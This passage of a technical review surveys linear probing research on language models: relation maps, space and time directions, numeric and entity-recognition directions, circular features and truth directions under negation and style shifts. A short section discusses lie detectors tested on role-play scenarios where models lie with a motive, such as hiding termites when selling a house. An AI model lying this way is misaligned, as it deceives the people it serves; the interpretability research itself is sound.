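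The eigenvector method helps explain the failure on COPA. Each eigenvalue measures how consistently a direction separates the two texts of a pair, so a single large eigenvalue suggests that the pairs isolate one feature. On COPA, two eigenvalues stood out. The first direction separated unpleasant events, such as guests going hungry, from pleasant ones, such as guests being gracious, and predicted the right answer only 53% of the time. The second reached 70%, slightly better than the best of 30 runs of contrast-consistent search. The eigenvalues suggested, without labels, that the pairs differed in more than one feature, but Schouten and Bloem needed examples and labels to identify what each direction represented.

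Labels are also used, less obviously, to choose the sign of the direction and to balance "Yes" and "No" answers evenly. The need for balance is a serious limitation for safety uses. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* gives the example of asking whether a plan proposed by an AI would be catastrophic, where the answer should nearly always be "No".

Logic might still narrow the search to a few directions, which a researcher could then check individually. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be only a few. They cite Roger, who built several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy. They also argue that a model trained to predict internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own, so more logical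 requirements would not necessarily single out the model's knowledge. Labels do not fully solve this problem either, because they record what people think is true, and there may be no reliable labels for questions beyond human knowledge.

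## Can the contents of facts be read linearly?

A score along one direction can separate true statements from false ones, but the content of a fact may be any one of hundreds of values. To read which instrument a musician plays, for example, a linear method has to map the activation for any musician to the right instrument.

### Linear maps from subject to object

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one linear map per relation is enough. In "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and let o be the last-layer activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". The model gets from s to o through many non-linear steps, which together form a function F. The hypothesis is that for a fixed relation

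F(s) ≈ Ws + b,

with the same matrix W and vector b for every musician.

Hernandez and colleagues compute W from the model instead of training it. They use the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each entry of o for a small change in each entry of s. If activations had only one entry, the Jacobian would be the slope of a curve. For example, if F(2) = 5 and the slope there is 1.5, then near s = 2 the function is roughly 5 + 1.5(s − 2) = 1.5s + 2. They compute this kind of approximation for eight subjects, then average the Jacobians to get W and the constant terms to get b.

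The averaged slope W was too small. Moving from one subject to another changed o about 2.5 times as much as W predicted for athletes' sports, and 4.2 times as much for capital cities. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, point out that the average output of the example subjects then dominates the prediction, so the map returns much the same object for every subject. Hernandez and colleagues correct this by multiplying W by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J).

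A map's faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which its most probable next token matches the model's. The constant raised average faithfulness from 43% to 59%. The measure covers only the first token of the object, and only facts that the model got right.

### Which relations fit

The dataset covers 47 relations and over 10,000 facts. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. It was 84–87% for capital cities, depending on the wording, and 78–81% for sports, but only 41–46% for occupations. For company chief executives it stayed below 6%, although GPT-J named 69 of them correctly. Faithfulness tended to be lowest for relations whose objects are people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

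Running the map backwards tests whether the model uses what the map reads. If o′ is the output for a guitarist, then W⁻¹(o′ − o) is the change to s that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar". The inverse is approximate and keeps only the strongest directions of W, because the weak ones mostly amplify noise. After this edit, GPT-J continued the sentence about Miles Davis with "guitar live with his band". Such edits produced the intended object 81% of the time on average, and 94% for capitals. For almost every relation, the edits succeeded more often than the map matched the model's predictions, so a successful edit doesn't show that the map describes the whole computation.

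Later studies confirmed that relations differ widely, but cast doubt on the idea that each map encodes its own relation. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Maps often worked on other relations with a similar kind of answer, such as a capital city's country and a food's country. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, like "country of X". Some overlaps were superficial. For example, the map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

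They also compressed all 47 maps, which contain 788 million numbers, into a model with fewer than a million, and this model gave more correct answers than the original maps. But on an extended set of 79 relations, the compressed maps were right for only 42% of facts held out from training, while always guessing the relation's most common answer was right for 30%. A map can therefore score fairly well while extracting little about the particular subject.

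Rohweder and colleagues found the same spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5% for capitals to 7.5% for people's fathers. They then tried to predict a relation's faithfulness without using the relation. They put each subject in the prompt "{} is known for", used averaged Jacobians to rank words by how likely the subject's activation made them, and checked how high the model's answer to the relation's question ranked. Across 28 relations, how high the answer ranked had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. So a relation seems to be linearly decodable mainly when its answer is already prominent in the subject's activation. Both measurements rely on Jacobians, which could account for some of the correlation. However, objects that the model mentioned when it wrote freely about the subject also tended to rank higher.

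The exceptions depended on the number of possible answers. A person's gender was easier to decode than the ranking predicted, because the map only had to choose between two words, while parents' names were harder. Scoring only the first token also inflated some results. The model's answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could match the first token without identifying the university. Rohweder and colleagues also cite evidence that relations are easier to decode when their subjects and objects often appear together in the training data.

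The wording of the relation may matter more than the first results suggested. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained probe instead of the Jacobian, which it calls a crude approximation. The results varied between models and layers, and rephrasing the relation affected some cases more than others.

### Coordinates and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for directions that encode quantities. They gave Llama-2 models news headlines or the names of places, people and works, and recorded the activation at the last token. They then used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict latitude and longitude for places and a date for everything else.

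R² measures the accuracy of the predictions. It equals 1 minus the ratio of their total squared error to the total squared error from always guessing the average, so perfect predictions score 1 and guessing the average scores 0. The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter model, with results from a small non-linear network for comparison.

| Dataset | Items | R², linear | R², network | Ranking error: usual / held-out block |
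|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 / 0.164 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 / 0.188 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 / 0.433 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 / 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 / 0.122 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 / 0.200 |

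The network scored barely higher than the linear probe, so nearly all the information these probes could find was linear. Asking for the coordinates or date in the prompt also made little difference to the scores, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them.

A linear probe could predict latitude with a high R² even if the model had no map of the world. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country but none for latitude. The probe could store each country's approximate latitude in its own weights, such as 46 for the France direction and 52 for the Poland direction. It would place Paris and Marseille at the same latitude, but its R² across the world would still be high because most of the variation in latitude is between countries.

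Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving a whole country out of the probe's training data, since a probe that had only memorized a latitude for each country would have none for the missing one. The last column of the table gives the error, which is the share of other items whose predicted positions are closer to an item's true position than its own prediction is. Lower is better, and guessing gives 0.5. For world places, the error more than doubled but stayed well below 0.5. The probes put missing countries in roughly the right direction from the rest of the world, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence for a real map, because features for regions that cross borders could also explain it. The evidence is better for dates, since leaving out a whole century barely affected the error for historical figures.

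Even if the map is real, the model might not use it to make predictions. In the 7-billion-parameter model, Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron whose activity rose with the release dates of songs, films and books. Setting this neuron to different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. This is direct evidence that the model uses information about time, but it covers only three examples and doesn't test the probe's direction.

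*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for how such maps arise. How often two months appear together in text depends only on the time between them. The paper proves that similar regularities lead word-embedding models to arrange months in a circle and years along a smooth curve, and to encode cities' coordinates so that linear probes can read them. Its predictions also matched representations in large language models. Learning to predict text can therefore produce a readable map without any training on geography, but this does not show whether the model uses the map.

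### Birth years and other numbers

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) read numeric facts and also changed them. They asked Llama-2-13B for one of six properties, such as birth year, population or elevation, of 1,000 well-known people or places. They used the model's own answers as labels, whether or not the answers were right.

They used partial least squares, which looks for directions along which activations vary together with the labels. Its first direction is proportional to

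Σ (xᵢ − μ)(yᵢ − ȳ),

where xᵢ is an activation, yᵢ the corresponding year, and μ and ȳ are the averages. Activations for later years therefore pull the direction one way, and those for earlier years pull it the other way. If y were only 1 for true and 0 for false, this would be the difference-in-means direction. The method then repeats the procedure on what the first direction leaves unexplained.

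Seven such components predicted the model's birth-year answers with an R² of 0.91. For the other properties, R² was at least 0.79, except for elevation, where it was 0.43. Two to six dimensions out of 5,120 generally held 95% of the information that the method could find. Gurnee and Tegmark needed 50 to 100 principal components to capture similar information, because PCA does not use the labels.

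Heinzerling and Inui then steered the model along single components. They asked what year the philosopher Karl Popper was born and edited the activations in five layers, at up to four tokens around his name. The unedited model correctly answered 1902.

| Edit strength | Answer, component 1 | Answer, component 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
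| −0.1 | 1887 | 1882 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |

Component 1 was the most closely related to birth year in the activations, but editing along component 5 gave a more orderly sequence of answers. Across 100 people not used to find the directions, the rank correlation between edit strength and the year the model answered was 0.84, where 1 would mean that a stronger edit always gave a later year.

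These edits control the order of the answers better than their size. When Heinzerling and Inui increased the population of Zittau, a German town, the answers jumped from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, about the populations of China and the world. The edits also affected other properties, with an average correlation of 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. Some side effects are reasonable, since someone born later should usually die later. But the correlations were closer in the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, at 0.65 and 0.53, which suggests that its directions partly encode whether a number is large or small, regardless of what it measures.

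### Recognizing a name

A direction can also encode whether a model can recall facts about a subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They looked for sparse autoencoder directions that were active on known names but not on unknown ones, or the reverse, and ranked each direction by its worst result across the four types of subject to find ones that worked for all of them. The best came from the middle layers. One was active on "LeBron James", and another on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

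Steering along these directions changed whether the chat models answered. Adding the unknown-name direction made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost every question, even one about a well-known basketball player. When Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction, it refused far less often. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were very large, about twice as long as the activations themselves.

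The directions seem to work partly by changing attention. Certain attention heads, the separate units in an attention layer, normally carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt. Adding the unknown-name direction made these heads attend less to the name, even for known names.

A model may recognize a player but still give the wrong birthplace, so Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for directions that predicted errors when a model did not refuse. The best one in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model reached an AUROC of 0.732. It was also active on sentences about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation, so it probably encodes the general idea that something is unknown.

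### Days and months on a circle

Language models represent some content in more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. The two coordinates of a point on a circle depend on each other, whereas latitude and longitude might split into two independent parts.

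The circle lies in a plane, so linear probes can read it. Suppose the seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1. Along the direction from the centre to Wednesday, Wednesday scores 1, Tuesday and Thursday score 0.62, and the other days score below 0. A threshold of 0.8 therefore identifies Wednesday. But no single direction puts all seven days in order, because Sunday is next to Monday on the circle. The circle is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every feature is a single direction.

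Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but correctly answered only 8 and 10. In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

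They also found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle encodes continuous time. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also supported this view, reporting that distances along such curves match distances between the model's outputs. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this interpretation of the circle in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change along a time-of-day direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

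Gupta and colleagues also steered the model gradually around the circle. Edits near the output changed its predictions smoothly, as in the earlier work, but edits at layer 2 changed them little near each day and then suddenly between days. When a sentence expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed in line with one of the days and moved towards the centre, rather than into the gap between them. The model therefore seems to represent seven separate days that happen to lie on a circle. Gupta and colleagues note that this may not apply to properties that vary continuously, such as colour.

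Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B does calendar arithmetic by adding numbers rather than by moving around the circle of months. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the part of the activation that held the sum into an ordinary addition prompt, the model answered with the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The circle of months did not appear at the end of the prompt until several layers after the addition.

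This is compatible with the experiments of Engels and colleagues, who edited the activation at the name of the day or month. That edit changes which day or month the model starts from, however it then calculates the answer. The addition uses separate circles, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers and are the same for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. When the model got a question wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, copying the result into an addition prompt still produced the right sum 63% of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly and failed only when converting the sum to a month.

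## Do true and false statements separate along one direction?

A statement is either true or false, so in principle a single direction could separate true statements from false ones regardless of topic and wording. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) found encouraging early results in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false ones by giving one item another item's property, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

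Azaria and Mitchell trained a small non-linear network to classify statements as true or false from the activations at the end of each statement, and tested it on topics left out of its training. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b, an early Meta model, and 83% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For LLaMA-2, it ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. Asking OPT directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave only 54% accuracy. A network trained on BERT's activations also reached 54%, so the wording of the statements alone probably doesn't explain the higher accuracy on OPT and LLaMA-2.

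Azaria and Mitchell also listed the network's outputs for a few sentences of their own, two of which contained a negation. The network gave "Humans don't need water" a 3% probability of being true and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" 8%. Both sentences are false, but a network that gave every negated sentence a low probability would also have classified them correctly.

### Statements with "not"

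Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested negation properly. They rebuilt the classifier on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model and negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, which reversed their truth values. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy across three late layers.

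| Test statements | Training without negations | Training with some negations |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | – |
| Scientific facts, negated | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | – |
| Companies, negated | 43–56% | 57–63% |

An accuracy of 37% is well below chance, so the classifier had apparently learned a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

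For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements about companies to the training data before testing on negated facts, and added negated facts before testing on negated statements about companies. They took the small improvement as further evidence that the classifier was not detecting truth. However, the 550 negated statements about companies made up only about 3% of the training data, which also contained the affirmative version of every test statement, with the opposite label. A classifier that memorized those labels and ignored "not" would therefore get the negated versions wrong. Training on a balanced mixture of affirmative and negated statements might have worked much better.

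### Pictures of true and false statements

Marks and Tegmark responded by building datasets in which little varies except truth. Each follows one template.

| Dataset | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. | 1,496 |
| Spanish words | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. | 354 |
| Comparisons with "larger" | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | 1,980 |
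| Comparisons with "smaller" | Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two. | 1,980 |
| Two city statements joined by "and" | It is the case both that … and that … | 1,500 |
| Two city statements joined by "or" | It is the case either that … or that … | 1,500 |

They also made negated versions of the first two datasets. For the "and" statements, they made each half true independently with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so that both halves are true half the time and the dataset is balanced. The comparisons use only numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, because an earlier LLaMA model spaced small numbers much further apart than large ones. With a wider range, the size of the numbers would have dominated the principal components.

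These datasets also help to distinguish truth from how probable a text is. Truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave to the affirmative city statements, and −0.63 for the negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model ranks "France" as the most probable country, which would make the statement false. Marks and Tegmark added 10,000 passages of non-factual text that end in either a likely or an unlikely token, to study probability separately.

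They then plotted the activations at the full stop along the top two principal components. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, true and false statements separated in each of these datasets. The separation appeared in the early-middle layers, and in later layers for more complex statements, such as those joined by "and". In the 13-billion-parameter model, the first principal component of the city statements also separated true from false statements in other datasets, including some with much more varied wording.

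True and false statements did not always separate along the same direction in different datasets. For comparisons using "larger" and "smaller", the result depended on the size of the model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the statements clustered by superficial features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones, but the directions for "larger" and "smaller" were opposite. In the 70-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated along the same direction for both kinds of comparison.

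A similar change occurred across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model. In early layers, the direction from false to true for city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles by about layer 12 and lined up in later layers.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like close association, which links "Paris" to "France" even when the sentence contains "not". Later layers may represent truth more prominently. However, the plots cannot show which layer first represents truth, because an early layer could already contain a truth direction too weak to appear in the top two components.

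### A general direction and a polarity-sensitive one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that two directions produce this pattern. They approximate the activation at the end of a statement as

a = μ + τG + τpP.

Here μ is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. G is the general truth direction, and P is the polarity-sensitive one. Changing a statement from false to true moves its activation along G + P if the statement is affirmative and along G − P if it is negated.

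The product τp is the truth value that the statement would have without "not". "The city of Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so τp = (−1) × (−1) = 1, the same as for "The city of Paris is in France". G therefore encodes whether the whole statement is true, while P encodes whether the city is in the country. This makes P much like the association feature that Marks and Tegmark suggested.

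Suppose G is (1, 0) and P is perpendicular to it. The table shows how the length of P changes the angle between the affirmative and negated directions. The last column gives the score of a true negated statement along the affirmative direction, after subtracting μ.

| Length of P | Affirmative direction, G + P | Negated direction, G − P | Angle | Score of a true negated statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
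| 2 | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | 127° | −3 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 90° | 0 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | 53° | 0.75 |

The truth direction is G + P for affirmative statements and G − P for negated ones. When P is longer than G, these directions mostly oppose each other, and a probe trained on affirmative statements labels true negated statements false and false ones true. When the lengths are equal, the probe does no better than chance on negated statements. When P is shorter, the directions roughly align and the probe works on both kinds of statement. This holds whether or not G and P are at right angles, because the dot product of the two directions, (G + P) · (G − P), equals |G|² − |P|².

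In all three rows, however, true statements score 1 along G and false ones score −1. A single direction therefore separates all the statements, but a probe must be trained on both affirmative and negated examples to find it.

This would explain the below-chance accuracy that Levinstein and Herrmann found, if P was longer than G in the layers they used. It would also explain the pictures from LLaMA-2-13B, if P shrinks relative to G from layer to layer. Bürger and colleagues did not test this second explanation directly, because they chose one layer for each model.

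### Evidence for the two directions

Bürger and colleagues mainly studied the 8-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-3. They used affirmative and negated statements on six topics, and chose G and P to minimize the formula's squared error. On topics left out of the fit, G classified both kinds of statement accurately. P classified affirmative statements accurately but got nearly all the negated ones wrong, as the formula predicts. For this test, they centred each new topic and polarity separately, which would be harder for a single statement of unknown origin.

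They also tested whether two directions were enough. For each dataset, they averaged the centred activations of true and false statements separately, then applied PCA to these averages. With affirmative statements alone, the first component explained about 60% of the variance. With negated statements included, the first two components together explained more than 60%, and their cosine similarities with G and P were 0.87 and 0.93. Adding statements with "and" and "or" did not produce a prominent third component.

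G and P left a substantial share of the variance unexplained. After Bürger and colleagues removed both from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. They conclude that individual topics probably have their own features that correlate with truth. Balancing the topics in the training data helps keep these features out of G.

Their final detector scores each activation along G and along another direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements. Because scores tend to be closer to zero in longer statements, it multiplies the first score by the square root of the number of tokens. It then applies logistic regression to the two scores. The table compares the detector's accuracy with that of contrast-consistent search and of logistic regression on the whole activation.

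| Test | Bürger and colleagues' detector | Logistic regression | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements on new topics | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Statements with "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| Lies and truthful replies in role-play | 95% | 79% | 73% |

Logistic regression did just as well on new topics because it had also trained on both affirmative and negated statements. It can find a direction that works for both without a formula for P.

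Some scenarios in the role-play test gave the model a reason to lie, such as selling a house with hidden termites, but didn't tell it to lie. Matching scenarios left out that reason. The first author sorted 208 replies by hand, and the result in the table is based on the 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. The detector's advantage may come partly from its adjustments for length and polarity rather than from G alone. The version that Bürger and colleagues later published gives 94% accuracy both for lies and for factual statements.

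For comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", true and false statements separated along G but not along P, as if they were neither affirmative nor negated. But in LLaMA-2-13B, they had separated in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". The two-direction account does not explain this difference between models, and other kinds of statement could reveal further directions.

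### Which models pass the negation test?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that when probes fail on negated statements, the cause is the language model rather than the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about a topic and tested them on the negations. A probe passed if its AUROC was above 0.5.

| Models | Topics passed, out of six |
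|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 |

In the more capable models, the choice of probe made little difference. Bao and colleagues also repeated a simpler test, on affirmative statements about animals, with random numbers in place of Llama-3.1-8B's trained parameters. The AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes alone had not created the separation.

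The results suggest that more capable models handle negation more consistently, but the pass mark is so low that a nearly useless probe with an AUROC of 0.51 would pass. Bao and colleagues also tested each model at a single layer, although the angle between the affirmative and negated directions can change greatly from layer to layer.

A model may have a common truth direction even if one of its directions fails the test. In the first row of the worked example, the affirmative direction fails on negated statements, but G perfectly separates true from false statements of both kinds. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports the same pattern in a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, which combines the two kinds, reached 0.954 on the negated statements.

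The cosine similarity between the affirmative and negated directions in this model was −0.415. If G and P are at right angles, P is about 1.6 times as long as G. Vicidomini also looked for the direction along which true and false statements differed most, using both polarities without labelling them. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with P and 0.16 with G, as expected when P is longer. A method without labels can therefore easily produce a direction that reverses true and false for negated statements.

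### Does one direction suffice when the model knows the facts?

Vicidomini also studied affirmative statements in fourteen models with up to about 3 billion parameters. The statements came in pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." For each pair, Vicidomini subtracted one statement's activation from the other's, then found the direction along which the differences were largest overall. Unlike PCA, this method does not centre the differences, so it keeps the part that all the pairs share. Reversing a subtraction does not change the line the method finds, so labels are needed only to decide which direction along it means "true".

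The table compares this pair direction with a logistic regression probe in Qwen2.5-1.5B. CounterFact contains factual claims such as "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish".

| Statements | Pairs | Pair direction, AUROC | Labelled probe, AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

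The model could reproduce the common facts, but it correctly completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts. Vicidomini concludes that one direction captures most of the difference between true and false statements when a model can reproduce the facts, and that the difference spreads over more directions when it can't or when the facts are of different kinds.

The labelled probe, like the pair direction, scores each activation along one direction, so the gap between them is a poor measure of whether true and false statements separate along one direction. The probe may do better because it compensates for unrelated features, as in the earlier example with formal wording. The large gap on the mixed statements therefore shows that the pair direction is a poor choice there, but another single direction could still separate them.

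The effect of knowledge on the gap is also uncertain. The difference between 0.051 and 0.062 is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.02 that Vicidomini gives for an AUROC on 250 pairs. Vicidomini says the gap shrinks within each model family as the models know more, but some individual results do not fit this pattern. The chat version of Gemma-2-2b completed slightly fewer facts than the base version (34% against 36%), yet its gap was much smaller (0.007 against 0.098). The larger Granite model completed more facts than the smaller one (34% against 26%), but its gap was slightly wider.

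A model's factual knowledge was more clearly related to how well either method could distinguish true statements from false ones. As the share of facts completed rose from 28% to 40% across the five Qwen models, the pair direction's AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.844 and the labelled probe's from 0.762 to 0.883. If a model has not learned where an obscure person was born, its activations cannot reliably show whether a statement about the birthplace is true.

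In these models, the pair direction worked best between about a third and two thirds of the way through the layers. In nine of the models, Vicidomini then switched off the multilayer perceptrons in the three layers after this peak. This raised the AUROC at the end of those layers in all nine, by 0.05 to 0.21, so these perceptrons apparently make truth harder to read along one direction. Removing only what a perceptron wrote along the truth direction recovered far less, about 0.014 on average, so writing against that direction explains only a small part of the loss.

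Different kinds of facts also had somewhat different truth directions. Vicidomini found a separate direction for each of 33 relations in CounterFact, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer. Some relations had no usable direction in some models. Only 13 reached an AUROC of 0.6 in OLMo-2-1B, compared with 27 in Gemma-2-2b. Among relations that reached this threshold, the angles between directions followed a similar pattern across models, with an average correlation of 0.80 after correcting for measurement noise. Some of the differences between relations are therefore systematic, and a direction fitted to one kind of fact may work well on some others and poorly on the rest.

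## Does a direction learned on some facts work on others?

In large enough models, a truth direction found on one set of simple statements usually works on statements about other topics and still works fairly well when the writing style changes. It works less well on statements that take several steps to check and on answers to a different kind of question, and it can fail almost completely on lies. Researchers disagree about whether these failures mean models have no general truth direction, or only that a narrow training set does not reveal it.

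### New topics and sentence forms

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities or on comparisons of numbers, then tested them on all their other datasets. Three of these came from earlier work and had more varied, sometimes ambiguous statements, such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable." The most striking transfer was in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, where probes trained only on number comparisons using "larger" and "smaller" correctly classified over 95% of the statements about Spanish words. This held for difference in means, logistic regression and contrast-consistent search.

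Probes transferred better in larger models. Greater knowledge alone would not explain this, since a model could store many facts about both numbers and Spanish but represent the truth of statements about each subject along unrelated directions.

Training on statements together with their opposites also helped. Adding negated statements about cities mainly improved accuracy on negated statements about Spanish words. Adding "smaller" comparisons to "larger" ones improved accuracy too, even though neither kind resembles most of the test statements. A probe trained only on "larger" comparisons can do well by detecting whether the first number is bigger. Once "smaller" comparisons are included, statements with a bigger first number are true half the time and false half the time, so detecting this no longer helps.

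Text probability could also explain the result on Spanish words. True statements in that dataset are much more probable as text than false ones (a correlation of 0.95), and a probe trained to tell likely from unlikely endings of non-factual passages also classified them accurately. But that probe did worse than chance on datasets where the true statements are less probable, so probability can't explain why probes trained on true and false statements did well across the datasets as a whole. In the 70-billion-parameter model, difference in means transferred well from number comparisons but poorly from cities and their negations, and that failure remains unexplained.

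### Changes in style and source

Two datasets usually differ in several ways, including their topics, their style and how their false answers were written. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, separated some of these differences. They took 500 medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's notes and internet slang.

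Probes trained on the textbook versions in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters had an average AUROC of 0.775 on new textbook questions. The table shows how much the AUROC fell when one thing changed. The first row is for separate probes trained on seven medical specialties and tested on eight others.

| Change | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Other medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Other writing styles | 0.10 |
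| Medical questions from MMLU, a general benchmark | 0.12 |
| Questions from MedMCQA, an Indian entrance exam | 0.21 |

Changing the specialty barely affected performance. The effect of style is less certain, because Mishra and colleagues used the test questions to pick the best layer for each style, but kept the layer fixed when they changed exams. Other ways of choosing the layer gave drops of 0.08 to 0.16 for style, so changing the style may reduce performance as much as moving to MMLU. Training on a mixture of all four styles recovered 0.06 on the three styles other than textbook. On 84 questions that the public had posted online, the textbook probes had an AUROC of about 0.69 in the two larger models, but only 0.54 and 0.61 in the two smaller ones.

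On MedMCQA, the probes' AUROC dropped to between 0.52 and 0.60, close to guessing. Rewriting 100 of the questions as MedQA-style case descriptions left it at 0.56, so the question format was not the cause. Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how the exam's wrong answers were written. Another possibility is that the models had learned fewer of the right answers, which would lower the score of any direction.

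Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, made harsher changes to the statements. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of the film character Yoda, and translated statements into French and Spanish. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe's AUROC on Azaria and Mitchell's statements started at 0.96 or higher, then fell as the model assigned the text lower probability. Translation lowered AUROC more than its effect on probability would predict.

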